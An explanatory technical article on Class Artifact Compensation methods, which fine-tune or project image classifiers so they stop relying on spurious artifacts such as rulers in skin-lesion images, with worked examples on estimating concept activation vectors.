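# Class Artifact Compensation by fine-tuning: Augmentative ClArC and Right-Reason ClArC

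## Shortcuts, artifacts and concept directions

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods for making a trained image classifier stop relying on an artifact. An artifact is a feature unrelated to the task that occurs mostly with one class in the training data, such as a copyright tag on pictures of horses or a ruler beside a malignant skin lesion. Every ClArC method represents the artifact as a direction in the network's internal activations. Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) and Right-Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) use that direction to fine-tune the model, which means training it for a short while longer. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the Technical University of Berlin developed the family from 2019 onwards.

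### How a classifier comes to rely on an artifact

Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the labels, and the network can use any feature that helps it do so. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but fails under other conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location rather than shape. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fit the training pictures equally well.

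In ClArC, the shortcut is a model's reliance on an artifact. Networks seem to favor such features. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe this as simplicity bias, meaning that when several cues predict the label, a network tends to pick those that are easy to fit, such as a background texture, a color cast or a watermark, over more complex features that are relevant to the task. The ClArC papers call this reliance Clever Hans behavior, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.

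Skin-lesion images contain several well-documented artifacts. According to *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026), clinicians use rulers to measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers correlate with malignancy for reasons unrelated to how the lesion looks. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a melanoma classifier on three sets of 130 lesions each. Surgical ink markings raised its melanoma scores for benign moles and increased the rate of false alarms, according to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019). In the ISIC 2019 collection of skin images, colored band-aids appear only in the class of benign moles (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*), so a model that treats a band-aid as evidence that a lesion is benign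 may miss a cancer.

*(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) showed how much information a network can get from such cues. The researchers removed the colors inside the lesion, then its border, then its size, and the network still classified the images much better than chance.

### Why ordinary test accuracy gives no warning

The usual test set is a random sample of the same collection as the training set. If rulers correlate with malignant lesions in one, they do in the other, so a model that relies on the ruler scores well on both. Anders and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They colored 20 percent of the images of a single digit, trained a network, and repeated this for each of the ten digits. On a test set with the same share of colored images, all the networks reached about 99 percent accuracy. On a test set in which every image was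 colored, some dropped to about 10 percent, which is the accuracy of a network that assigns every image to the colored class. The accuracy of other networks barely fell, so an artifact in the data makes a shortcut possible but does not prove that a network uses it. Accuracy on the ordinary test set was only about 0.02 percent higher than on a test set without color, which was too small a difference to tell the two kinds of network apart.

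Shortcuts also occur outside toy settings. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but surprisingly badly on those from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to base its prediction on that hospital's share of pneumonia patients.

To expose a shortcut, the test data have to break the link between artifact and class. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) does this by adapting the "trap set" to skin images, with artifacts and malignancy correlated in one direction in the training split and in the opposite direction in the test split. Studies of ClArC mostly compare clean accuracy, on test images without the artifact, with biased accuracy, on test images that contain it. A successful correction may lower the ordinary test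 score because, as *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) explains, the corrected model loses an "unfair advantage" that it would not have had in a clinic.

### Why not delete the images and retrain?

One remedy is to delete every training image that contains the artifact and retrain the model. Anders and colleagues grant that this is simple and may be good enough when data are plentiful. But deleting an image because it shows a ruler also removes what the model could have learned from the lesion in it. The loss is worst where data are scarce, as they often are in medicine. Attia and Mukherjee's training split of HAM10000, a public archive of skin images, contains 774 melanomas and 6,224 other lesions. If rulers appear mostly in the melanoma images, deletion would mostly shrink the class that is already much smaller.

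Retraining also takes as much time and compute as the first training, which can be a lot for a large model. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) likewise object that cleaning, augmenting or resampling the data requires full retraining, and that cleaning either shrinks the training set or takes an impractical amount of labor.

A less laborious option keeps the images as they are. Someone marks the artifact's pixels in each image, and fine-tuning penalizes the model for using them. Dreyer and colleagues object that these masks take a lot of work to make and only make sense for artifacts with a definite location. A mask can mark a ruler, but it can't isolate a shift in brightness or color, which covers the whole image, including the lesion. ClArC needs only a yes-or-no label per image for whether the artifact is present, and it operates inside the network.

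### Activations and concept directions

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, and one can cut the chain after any of them. Following Dreyer and colleagues, write the model as

f(x) = f̃(a(x)).

The feature extractor a consists of the layers up to the cut and maps an image x to a vector a(x) of m activations. The model head f̃ consists of the remaining layers and computes class scores from a(x) alone.

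Each image is thus a point in a space of m dimensions. Suppose x̃ is the same image as x with a ruler added. The ruler moves the point by a(x̃) − a(x). To say that the ruler is a direction in activation space is to say that this movement points roughly the same way for every image:

a(x̃) − a(x) ≈ c · h,

where h is a fixed vector and c a positive number that may vary from image to image. Kim and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2018 as a tool for explaining networks, gave such a vector the name concept activation vector (CAV). It rarely coincides with a single neuron, and there are several ways to estimate it from labeled images.

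A single vector may represent something as variable as a band-aid at one layer of a network but not at another, so this has to be tested. Anders and colleagues did so on a classifier trained on ISIC 2019, estimating a CAV for the colored band-aids and adding it to the activations of the images. At the deepest of the three layers they tried, this raised the average probability of the benign-mole class from 0.51 to 0.94. When they did the same with the raw pixels, the probability fell to zero, so the vector computed there did not work as a sign of benign moles. The rise at the deepest layer shows only that the vector carries something typical of benign moles, which need not be the band-aid. To check whether it was, the researchers used heatmaps of what the CAV responds to. These highlighted the band-aids at the deepest layer, but at a middle layer they fell partly on the moles.

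Simple artifacts that always occupy the same pixels tend to separate best in layers near the input, and more complex ones in deeper layers. In ImageNet photos, Anders and colleagues found a simple artifact, a laptop lid rendered from one fixed angle, and a more complex one, the bare torsos that appear with swimming trunks.

### Find, model, compensate

Fraunhofer HHI's *Class Artifact Compensation* describes the framework in three steps: identify an artifact, estimate a model of it, and change the predictor to compensate for it.

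Artifacts are hard to find because the affected images do not stand out in the network's activations. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on a quarter of the airplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and searched the activations for outliers. The search did barely better than chance. It worked perfectly in a comparison run where they simulated an attack by putting the patch on pictures of all kinds and relabeling them as airplanes. These were easier to detect because a patched frog differs more from the other images labeled "airplane" than a patched airplane does.

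ClArC therefore starts from the model's explanations, usually with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues published in 2019. For each image of a class, SpRAy computes a heatmap that shows how much each pixel contributed to the model's decision. It then groups similar heatmaps by spectral clustering. A cluster whose heatmaps all highlight the same watermark or ruler reveals the shortcut, and the images in that cluster are the ones to label as containing the artifact.

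A person still has to inspect the clusters, because the most distinct ones don't always show an artifact. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct of 32 clusters held valid pictures of swimming trunks, and the cluster of torsos ranked third. Delzer and Bender tested the whole procedure independently and found that SpRAy works poorly with complex features and with classes in which very few images break the correlation. Labeling by hand avoids the problem where it is feasible.

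The second step turns the labels into a CAV. The third is where the variants part ways:

- A-ClArC adds the artifact to the activations of samples from all classes during fine-tuning.
- Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) needs no training and fixes the activation along the CAV at its average for clean images.
- RR-ClArC fine-tunes with a penalty on the output's gradient along the CAV.
- Reactive ClArC applies the projection of P-ClArC only when certain conditions hold.

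Anders and colleagues introduced A-ClArC and P-ClArC in a paper released as a preprint in 2019 and later published in the journal *Information Fusion* (online in August 2021, in a volume dated 2022). Dreyer and colleagues presented RR-ClArC at the AAAI conference in 2024. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues introduced Reactive ClArC the same year in *Reactive Model Correction*.

All four methods correct an already trained model. The two fine-tuning variants freeze the feature extractor and update only the model head, because the vector h describes the artifact only while a(x) stays the same.

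### A two-feature example

A model small enough to work out by hand shows the problem, and it will serve to show the corrections too. Let the activations consist of two numbers, a(x) = (s, r). The lesion feature s is +1 for a malignant lesion and −1 for a benign one. The ruler feature r is 2 if there is a ruler in the picture and 0 if there is not. In the training data, rulers occur only with malignant lesions. The biased model head computes

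f̃(a) = s + 1.5r

and calls a lesion malignant if the score is positive.

| Image | s | r | Score | Verdict | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, ruler | +1 | 2 | +4 | malignant (right) | yes |
| Malignant, no ruler | +1 | 0 | +1 | malignant (right) | yes |
| Benign, no ruler | −1 | 0 | −1 | benign (right) | yes |
| Benign, ruler | −1 | 2 | +2 | malignant (wrong) | no |

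The model correctly classifies every training image and any test image from the same source. But it misclassifies a benign lesion with a ruler as malignant, with a score of −1 + 1.5 · 2 = +2, which is higher than the score of a malignant lesion without a ruler. If every test image contained a ruler and the two classes were equally common, accuracy would be 50 percent.

The score s alone would also have classified all the training images correctly. The ruler gets a weight because the usual training loss keeps falling as correct scores move further from zero. Images without a ruler have r = 0, so they don't affect the ruler weight. Those with a ruler are all malignant, so each of them raises the weight, and no benign image with a ruler lowers it. (The value 1.5 is illustrative; the final weight depends on how long training lasts and on any penalty for large weights.) Anders and colleagues show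 the same effect in a logistic regression with one useful axis and one artifact axis. When they add the artifact to some samples of one class, the boundary between the classes tilts, though it still separates all the training points.

In this example the artifact direction is h = (0, 1), at right angles to the lesion direction (1, 0). In a real network the two directions may overlap (entanglement), in which case a correction along h also affects the lesion feature. If the lesion weight stays at 1, a benign lesion with a ruler scores −1 + 2w, where w is the ruler weight, so a correction must bring w below 0.5 for the model to classify that image correctly.

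## How the artifact direction is estimated

In the two-feature example, the ruler direction was given. In a real network, researchers have to estimate it from images with and without the artifact, and the common methods can return very different vectors for the same images.

### From images to activation vectors

Dreyer and colleagues use a typical procedure, which starts with a set of images from the biased class, meaning the class in which the artifact mostly occurs. Each image has a label t that is 1 if the artifact is present and 0 if it is not. If the artifact is a ruler, the procedure would compare malignant lesions with a ruler to malignant lesions without one.

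The two-feature example shows why this restriction matters. Malignant images with a ruler have the activations (1, 2), and those without have (1, 0). The difference, (0, 2), reflects only the ruler. If the comparison group instead included all images without a ruler, half of them benign, its average would be (0, 0) and the difference would be (1, 2). This difference also includes the lesion feature, so correcting along it would weaken the model's ability to recognize cancer. Anders and colleagues also stay within the affected class when they compute the artifact's shift in their logistic-regression example.

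Next, the images go through the feature extractor. The output of a convolutional layer for one image is a stack of m feature maps. Each map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned feature occurs at each position. In ResNet-18, a widely used image network, the maps of the last convolutional layer have 7 by 7 positions. Dreyer and colleagues keep only the largest value of each map (max-pooling):

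aᵢ(x) = max over all positions (u, v) of aᵢ,ᵤ,ᵥ(x).

This leaves one number per map and discards the location, so a ruler produces similar vectors whether it is at the left or right edge. The remaining step is to compute a CAV h from the vectors a(x) and the labels t.

### Filter-CAVs and pattern-CAVs

The traditional method is to train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart and to use its weight vector as the CAV. This is a filter-CAV. Ridge regression, for example, finds the vector h and the offset b that minimize

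(1/n) Σᵢ (tᵢ − h · aᵢ − b)² + η‖h‖²,

where n is the number of images, aᵢ is short for a(xᵢ), and the constant η controls the penalty on large weights. A support vector machine (SVM), the most common choice for CAVs, takes labels t* of +1 and −1 and minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − t*ᵢ(h · aᵢ + b)) + η‖h‖².

The first term is zero for every image that is on the correct side of the boundary and far enough from it, so the images near the boundary or on the wrong side determine the result. Anders and colleagues used an SVM for their neural networks, but in the logistic-regression example they took the difference between the group means.

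Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed the pattern-CAV, which Dreyer and colleagues call the signal-CAV. It turns the regression around. Ridge regression predicts the label from the activations, whereas the pattern-CAV comes from predicting the activations from the label, by minimizing

Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − tᵢh − b‖²,

where b is now a vector too. The problem splits into one simple regression for each activation, and the solution is

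h = cov[a, t] / σₜ²,

where σₜ² is the variance of the labels.

With binary labels, this formula reduces to the difference of the two group means. Let p be the share of images with the artifact. The mean label is then p, and its variance is p(1 − p). Write ā⁺ for the mean activations of the images with the artifact, ā⁻ for those without it and ā for all of them. Since t − p equals 1 − p for an image with the artifact and −p for one without,

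cov[a, t] = p(1 − p)(ā⁺ − ā) − (1 − p)p(ā⁻ − ā) = p(1 − p)(ā⁺ − ā⁻).

Dividing by p(1 − p) gives h = ā⁺ − ā⁻.

Dreyer and colleagues leave out the division, which changes the vector's length but not its direction. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) lists the pattern-CAV beside FastCAV, a 2025 method whose vector also differs only in length. FastCAV subtracts the mean of all images from the mean of the concept images, which gives ā⁺ − ā = (1 − p)(ā⁺ − ā⁻).

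The pattern-CAV also has no setting to tune. For the regression-based CAVs, Dreyer and colleagues had to try eleven values of the regularization constant, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵.

### Why the best separator can point the wrong way

ClArC needs the direction in which the artifact moves the activations. A classifier's weight vector is the direction along which activations with and without the artifact overlap least, which can be different. Haufe and colleagues explained the difference in 2014 for linear classifiers in brain imaging. They call the weight vector a filter, which extracts a signal from the data and must also cancel distractors to do this well. A pattern describes how the signal appears in the data. Pahde and colleagues applied the argument to CAVs, counting as a distractor anything unrelated to the concept label, including noise and other concepts.

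A variant of the two-feature example makes this concrete. Within the malignant class, the ruler still raises r by 2 on average and leaves s alone, so the mean difference is (0, 2). But now s and r vary from image to image, each with a variance of 1, and they have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both rise with the contrast of the photo. If the two groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear separator is the linear discriminant Σ⁻¹(ā⁺ − ā⁻). Here the inverse of Σ has 1/0.36 on the diagonal and −0.8/0.36 off it, so

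Σ⁻¹(0, 2) = (−1.6, 2) / 0.36.

The cosine between this vector and the true direction (0, 1) is 2/√(1.6² + 2²) = 0.78, an angle of about 39 degrees. The difference of means has a cosine of 1.

The ruler does not affect s, but the negative weight on s is useful because s carries information about the contrast. A high value of r may come from a ruler or from high contrast, and subtracting 0.8s removes much of the effect of contrast. The score r − 0.8s has the same gap of 2 between the groups as r alone, but a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 1. With a threshold halfway between the groups, it misclassifies about 5 percent of the images, against 16 percent for r alone. But moving an image's activations along the filter would also lower the lesion feature, which a real ruler does not do.

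Pahde and colleagues prove a more general version of this. When noise is correlated between the artifact direction and another direction, the data vary less along a tilted weight vector than along the true one, for the same gap between the groups. With the tilted vector, logistic regression therefore reaches a higher expected likelihood, and an SVM reaches a wider expected margin if the sample is large enough. Their simulations also show that, when the groups overlap, an SVM's direction can change with the random seed used to generate the data.

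Differences in scale can cause an even larger error. Suppose one activation becomes γ times as large for every image. Logistic regression without a penalty then divides that activation's weight by γ, which keeps its predictions the same, but the artifact's effect on the activation is multiplied by γ. If the filter and the true direction were both (1, 1) at first, multiplying the first activation by 10 changes the true direction to (10, 1) and the filter to (0.1, 1), and their cosine falls from 1 to 0.20. The pattern-CAV changes in the same way as the true direction, so the two stay aligned. Pahde and colleagues describe this as invariance under feature scaling, although the vector itself does change.

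Normalizing the activations first reduces this problem, though people commonly omit the step, according to Pahde and colleagues. They tried centering the activations, dividing them by their maximum, and doing both. Scaling brought the filter-CAVs closer to the true direction, but the pattern-CAV was better aligned with every kind of preprocessing.

A misaligned vector can also lead to a wrong conclusion about whether the model has a shortcut. In another simulation by Pahde and colleagues, the model computes x₁ − x₂ and the concept lies along (1, 1), so adding the concept cannot change the output. The sensitivity measured with the pattern-CAV was correctly zero, while the sensitivity measured with an SVM depended on the direction of the noise.

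### What the difference of means absorbs

The pattern-CAV includes every average difference between the two groups, even those the artifact didn't cause. Among malignant images, for example, those with a ruler may show more obvious cancers. Suppose the lesion feature s averages 1.5 in malignant images with a ruler and 0.5 in those without. The difference of means is then (1, 2), and its cosine with the ruler's true direction falls to 0.89. Restricting the comparison to one class removes the difference between classes, but not differences like this within the class. A filter-CAV doesn't reliably avoid this problem, because the linear discriminant points in the same direction as the difference of means when the activations have equal variances and no correlation.

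Collecting more images of the same kind would not help either. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that, for a fixed set of concept images and N random comparison images, the total variance of the mean difference shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Schnoor and colleagues report the same rate for the usual kinds of CAV. As the sample grows, the estimate therefore converges to (1, 2) rather than (0, 2). If both groups are random samples, the smaller one limits the precision, and in ClArC this is usually the group with the artifact. In one of the data sets of Pahde and colleagues, only 1 percent of the melanoma images contained the artifact.

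P-ClArC's projection leaves all other concepts untouched only if the network encodes them at right angles to the artifact direction. Anders and colleagues call this a strong assumption.

### Measuring alignment with paired images

To find out how good a CAV is, one needs the true direction, and for an artifact that can be added to an image at will there is a direct way to get it. Dreyer and colleagues took a clean image x, inserted the artifact to get x̃, and recorded the change in activations Δa(x) = a(x̃) − a(x). They then computed two scores. The sample-wise alignment is the average cosine between the CAV and each image's own change:

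s = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(h, Δa(xᵢ)).

The overall alignment is the cosine between the CAV and the average change:

s̄ = cos(h, (1/n) Σᵢ Δa(xᵢ)).

The overall score is generally higher because averaging cancels variation between individual images. If the artifact moves one image by (1, 2) and another by (−1, 2), the CAV (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.89 with each shift and 1 with their average.

Dreyer and colleagues added artifacts to three data sets. They brightened hand X-rays from the Pediatric Bone Age collection, printed timestamps on ImageNet photos, and hid a text message in the lowest bits of the pixel values of ISIC 2019 skin images, where it is barely visible. On VGG-16, an older and fairly large image network, the overall alignment of the signal-CAVs was above 90 percent, while that of the CAVs from SVMs and from ridge, lasso and logistic regression was below 60 percent. The sample-wise alignment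 of the signal-CAVs was often twice that of the others. ResNet-18 and the smaller EfficientNet-B0 showed a similar trend. Low scores for single images often had a harmless explanation. For example, a black timestamp on a dark background hardly changes the picture.

Pahde and colleagues extended the comparison to all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. They used timestamps on skin images, brightened hand X-rays, and FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds in which a single body part defines each class. At every layer and on all three data sets, the pattern-CAV was significantly better aligned than the SVM's filter-CAV. The filter-CAV was better at separating the groups, as measured by the AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept has a higher value of h · a(x) than a random image without it. A high AUC is therefore poor evidence that a vector is suitable for ClArC. Pahde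 and colleagues suggest that a filter-CAV may be the better choice when the task is only to detect whether a concept is present.

These experiments favored the pattern-CAV in one respect, because the researchers inserted the artifacts themselves. If they chose the images without regard to content, those with and without the artifact differ on average only in the artifact, as in a randomized trial, and the difference of means approaches the true average change as the sample grows. The scores are convincing evidence that filter-CAVs can misestimate the artifact direction even under these conditions, but they don't measure how much a pattern-CAV picks up other differences between images when the artifact is a real ruler that clinicians placed beside some lesions and not others.

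For real artifacts, Pahde and colleagues made paired images by cutting band-aids, rulers and skin markings out of some pictures and pasting them onto others. They used these pairs to evaluate corrected models, but their published alignment scores come from the controlled data sets. They warn that the automatic masks used for this cutting and pasting are error-prone.

Without paired images, the usual check is a heatmap of the pixels that contribute to h · a(x), as Anders and colleagues made for the colored band-aids. Dreyer and colleagues found that this check can miss a bad direction. On their three controlled data sets, the heatmaps of all CAV types highlighted the artifact about equally well, despite the large differences in alignment. The heatmaps differed visibly only on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the artifact was a shirt collar that rarely appears with blond hair.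 There, the heatmaps of the SVM and ridge vectors also highlighted unrelated features, including parts of the background. One likely reason the check is so weak is that many activations may respond to the same timestamp. A vector that gives them the wrong relative weights still highlights the right pixels, even though it points in the wrong direction.

Another check is to look at the activations with the largest weights in the CAV. For a timestamp on skin images, Pahde and colleagues found that the pattern-CAV relied on feature maps that respond to the timestamp, while the filter-CAV also included unrelated ones. The type of CAV also affects the corrected model. Dreyer and colleagues found that the CAV types ranked the same by the corrected model's accuracy on images with the artifact as they did by alignment.

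### Choosing the layer

A CAV belongs to one layer, which the user has to choose. Anders and colleagues recommend the layer where the artifact is most distinct, which tends to be deeper for more complex artifacts. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer throughout because they considered it the most likely to represent different concepts separately. Pahde and colleagues also used the last convolutional layer for ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, but in VGG-16 they corrected the artificial artifacts after the 11th of the 13 convolutional layers and the band-aid after the 12th.

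The choice of layer also affects how much of the model can change, because the layers up to the cut stay frozen. A late cut leaves few layers that can learn to do without the artifact, while an early cut leaves more, but at a layer where a complex artifact may not yet have a consistent direction. Dreyer and colleagues concede that the last convolutional layer may not always be best and call the choice an open question. When paired images are available, one can at least compute the alignment at every layer and rule out those where it is poor.

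### Separating overlapping concepts

Newer work addresses the pattern-CAV's tendency to capture other features that occur together with the artifact. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, computed pattern-CAVs for the 40 labeled attributes of CelebA. Attributes that often appear together, such as beards and mustaches, had similar vectors. When the researchers added the "necktie" vector to the internal code of an image generator, the person in the picture gained a mustache and eyeglasses as well as a necktie.

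Their remedy is to optimize all the vectors together with the loss

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²,

where L_CAV is the regression loss of the pattern-CAV, the rows of C are the CAVs and I is the identity matrix. For vectors of length 1, the entries of CCᵀ are the cosines between pairs of CAVs, so the second term is smallest when all of them are at right angles. The constant α sets the balance, and a further weight makes it possible to concentrate on chosen pairs. After 300 rounds of optimization the vectors were almost perfectly orthogonal, and the AUC had changed little. When α was very large, the AUC dropped sharply.

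To test this on a shortcut, Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40 percent of the blond portraits and 0.5 percent of the others. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. If the two effects add up, the pattern-CAV for the timestamp contains the timestamp's effect plus 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 times the box's effect. When they applied P-ClArC to a VGG-16 network with the ordinary pattern-CAV, accuracy on images with the timestamp rose slightly, but clean accuracy dropped significantly. With the orthogonal CAV, the model did well on both. Part of the drop with the ordinary pattern-CAV may have come from blond hair rather than the box, because Erogullari and colleagues define their vectors over images of all classes, and the timestamp occurred mostly with blond hair.

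The method has only been shown to help P-ClArC, which removes the direction; A-ClArC and RR-ClArC may respond differently. It also needs labels for the concept that overlaps with the artifact. Without labels for how conspicuous each lesion is, for example, the loss cannot separate that feature from the ruler. If adding a ruler changes some of the activations that the network uses for lesions, the true directions overlap, and making the vectors orthogonal moves the CAV away from the artifact's actual effect. The AUC that Erogullari and colleagues monitor would not reliably reveal this, because it measures separability, and the poorly aligned filter-CAVs have the highest scores. Paired images would show whether this happens, and the timestamp experiment could have provided them.

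## Augmentative ClArC: adding the artifact to every class

A ruler helps a model predict malignancy only because rulers appear beside malignant lesions and not benign ones. If they appeared equally often beside both, a ruler would carry no information about the class. A-ClArC creates this situation during fine-tuning by adding the artifact to the activations of images from all classes. The labels stay the same, so a model that relies on the artifact makes errors on its training data.

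In the two-feature example, the training data contain no benign lesion with a ruler, the one case that the biased head f̃(a) = s + 1.5r gets wrong. A-ClArC creates this case by changing the activations of a benign image without a ruler from (−1, 0) to (−1, 2). The score is now +2 although the label is still "benign", which produces a large loss, and training lowers the ruler weight to reduce it. At the start, with the usual logistic loss, such an image pushes the weight down about 50 times as hard as a malignant image with a ruler pushes it up, because the model already classifies the malignant image correctly with a score of +4.

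Anders and colleagues point out that adding an artifact to images is often easier to model than the alternative, removing it from the images that have it. For example, an opaque watermark destroys the pixels underneath, but anyone with a copy of the watermark can paste it onto a clean image.

### Three ways to add the artifact

The artifact model is a function that adds the artifact to a clean sample, ideally without changing anything else. Natural data rarely contain the same sample with and without the artifact, so Anders and colleagues pair every clean sample with every artifact sample and look for the function that minimizes the average squared distance between the transformed clean sample and the artifact sample. They use three forms of this function.

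The simplest adds the same vector to every sample:

a′(x) = a(x) + h.

The best choice of h is then the difference between the two group means, ā⁺ − ā⁻, which is the pattern-CAV. In their logistic regression, Anders and colleagues added this shift to some samples of the other class and continued training. The tilted decision boundary returned almost to the position it has when the data contain no artifact.

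For the hidden layers of a neural network, they propose a map that sets the activation along the CAV to a fixed value. Let v be the CAV scaled to length 1 and z a reference point in activation space. Then

a′(x) = (I − vvᵀ)a(x) + vvᵀz.

The first term removes the part of a(x) that lies along v, and the second puts in the corresponding part of z. In A-ClArC, z is the mean activation of the images with the artifact. Multiplying out the brackets shows that this map also adds a multiple of v:

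a′(x) = a(x) + v(vᵀz − vᵀa(x)) = a(x) + γ(x)v, where γ(x) = vᵀ(z − a(x)).

Dreyer and colleagues write the method in this second way, as does *Reveal to Revise* (2023), which applies the method as one step in a longer cycle of finding and correcting biases. γ(x) measures how far an image is from the average artifact image along v. It is large for most clean images and close to zero for most images that already contain the artifact. With a pattern-CAV, the average of γ(x) over the clean images is vᵀ(ā⁺ − ā⁻) = ‖h‖, so on average this map moves clean images as far as the simple shift does.

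The third form mixes the sample with the artifact in a fixed ratio:

a′(x) = αa(x) + (1 − α)z.

Anders and colleagues designed the formula for images, where z holds the pixel values of a watermark and each pixel has its own α. Where the watermark doesn't cover the image, α is 1 and the pixels stay the same. They later applied the formula to activations, with α = 0.5 everywhere and the CAV in place of z.

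The three forms have different effects in the two-feature example. Here, (0, 2) is both the shift and the vector that goes into the mixture, and (1, 2) is the mean of the images with a ruler.

| Form | Benign, no ruler (−1, 0) | Malignant, ruler (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | (−1, 2) | (1, 4) |
| Map to the artifact mean | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Equal mixture | (−0.5, 1) | (0.5, 2) |

The mean shift adds a second ruler to an image that already has one, producing a value that no real image has. The map to the artifact mean leaves that image unchanged. The mixture halves the lesion feature along with everything else, so it disturbs the model in ways unrelated to the ruler. The drawback of the map is that it gives every transformed image the same value along v. If the ruler direction overlaps with a useful feature, those images lose the part of that feature along v.

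### The same map with a clean reference point

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) uses the same formula but sets z to the mean activation of the images without the artifact. It adds the map to the network as a layer and keeps it there when the model is in use.

In the two-feature example, the mean of the malignant images without a ruler is (1, 0), so the map sets r to 0 for every image. The score becomes s, and the model classifies all four kinds of image correctly without any training. For a linear model with weights w and bias b, Anders and colleagues show that one can build the map into the parameters:

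w′ = (I − vvᵀ)w, b′ = b + wᵀvvᵀz.

Here this changes the weights from (1, 1.5) to (1, 0) and leaves the bias at zero.

P-ClArC should leave clean images nearly unchanged, which it does if they vary little along v. When a model has several artifacts, the pseudocode in *Reactive Model Correction* applies one map with all the CAVs and computes z from the images that contain none of the artifacts.

A-ClArC needs training and P-ClArC often does not because their reference points differ. Delzer and Bender point out that the biased and ideal decision boundaries agree for images without the artifact, because the training data contained such images from every class. The boundaries disagree for images with the artifact. Setting r to 2 for every image without retraining would make the score s + 3, and the model would classify every lesion as malignant.

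Anders and colleagues note that P-ClArC suppresses the artifact but does not truly unlearn it. P-ClArC leaves the deep network's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning lets the model head give more weight to other features.

### The fine-tuning algorithm

Anders and colleagues give the procedure for a network with L layers and an artifact model at layer l:

1. Run the labeled images through layers 1 to l and collect their activations.
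2. Estimate the artifact model from these activations and the artifact labels.
3. Insert a module after layer l that applies the artifact model to each sample with probability p and otherwise passes the activations on unchanged.
4. Train the network on its usual task for a chosen number of epochs (passes through the training data), and update only layers l + 1 to L.

The loss function stays the same, and the fourth step needs only class labels because the module selects samples at random. Artifact labels are needed only for the images used to estimate the artifact model. The module acts before the model computes any class scores, so A-ClArC cannot correct one class without affecting the others, as Dreyer and colleagues note.

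Layers 1 to l stay frozen because the module always adds the same vector, which has to match what a real artifact does to the activations. If the early layers could change, training might lead them to encode real rulers in a third activation u instead of r. The module would keep adding rulers to r, and the model head would learn to ignore r. But real rulers would still reach the head through u, and they would still occur only with malignant lesions. Judging by the training loss, the correction would appear to have worked. Delzer and Bender warn that fine-tuning a model after P-ClArC carries the same risk, because if the early layers can change, the artifact may end up in a direction that the CAV no longer matches. When the module sits directly at the input (l = 0), no layers are frozen and the whole network trains.

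### How many images should receive the artifact

The probability p, which Anders and colleagues call the poison rate, has a larger effect than one might expect. The following arithmetic is an illustration and does not come from the ClArC papers.

Suppose a share q of the malignant images already has a ruler and no benign image does. The module adds a ruler with probability p in both classes. The share of images with a ruler becomes

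p + (1 − p)q among malignant images, and p among benign images.

The difference is (1 − p)q, so some of the correlation remains whenever p is below 1. If p and q are both 0.5, 75 percent of the malignant images and 50 percent of the benign ones now have a ruler. In the three data sets where Dreyer and colleagues inserted artifacts themselves, q ranged from 8 to 50 percent, so p = 0.5 would leave a difference of 4 to 25 percentage points.

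Raising p helps less than one would expect from these numbers, because a missing ruler is still evidence that an image is benign. The share of images without a ruler is (1 − p)(1 − q) among malignant images and 1 − p among benign ones, so the ratio of the two is 1 − q for every p below 1. With q = 0.5 and equally common classes, an image without a ruler is twice as likely to be benign as malignant, just as it was before the correction.

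In this example, the model head's lesion weight stays at 1, and training with the logistic loss chooses the ruler weight w and a bias b. With q = 0.5, the ruler weight falls from 1.5 to about 0.38 when p = 0.5 and to about 0.26 when p = 0.9. In both cases the model classifies all four kinds of image correctly but still uses the ruler, so it could misclassify a harder lesion, with s closer to zero.

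The ruler weight falls to zero if both classes have rulers equally often, which one can achieve by adding rulers only to benign images, with probability q. Anders and colleagues mention this kind of balancing as an option for classification tasks, though their algorithm uses the same p for all classes.

Setting p = 1 also removes the correlation, but the model head may then never learn to ignore the ruler. With the map to the artifact mean, r equals 2 in every training image, so the ruler adds the same amount, 2w, to every score. The loss therefore depends only on the sum 2w + b. Training brings this sum to zero, but the bias b can cancel 2w without w itself becoming zero.

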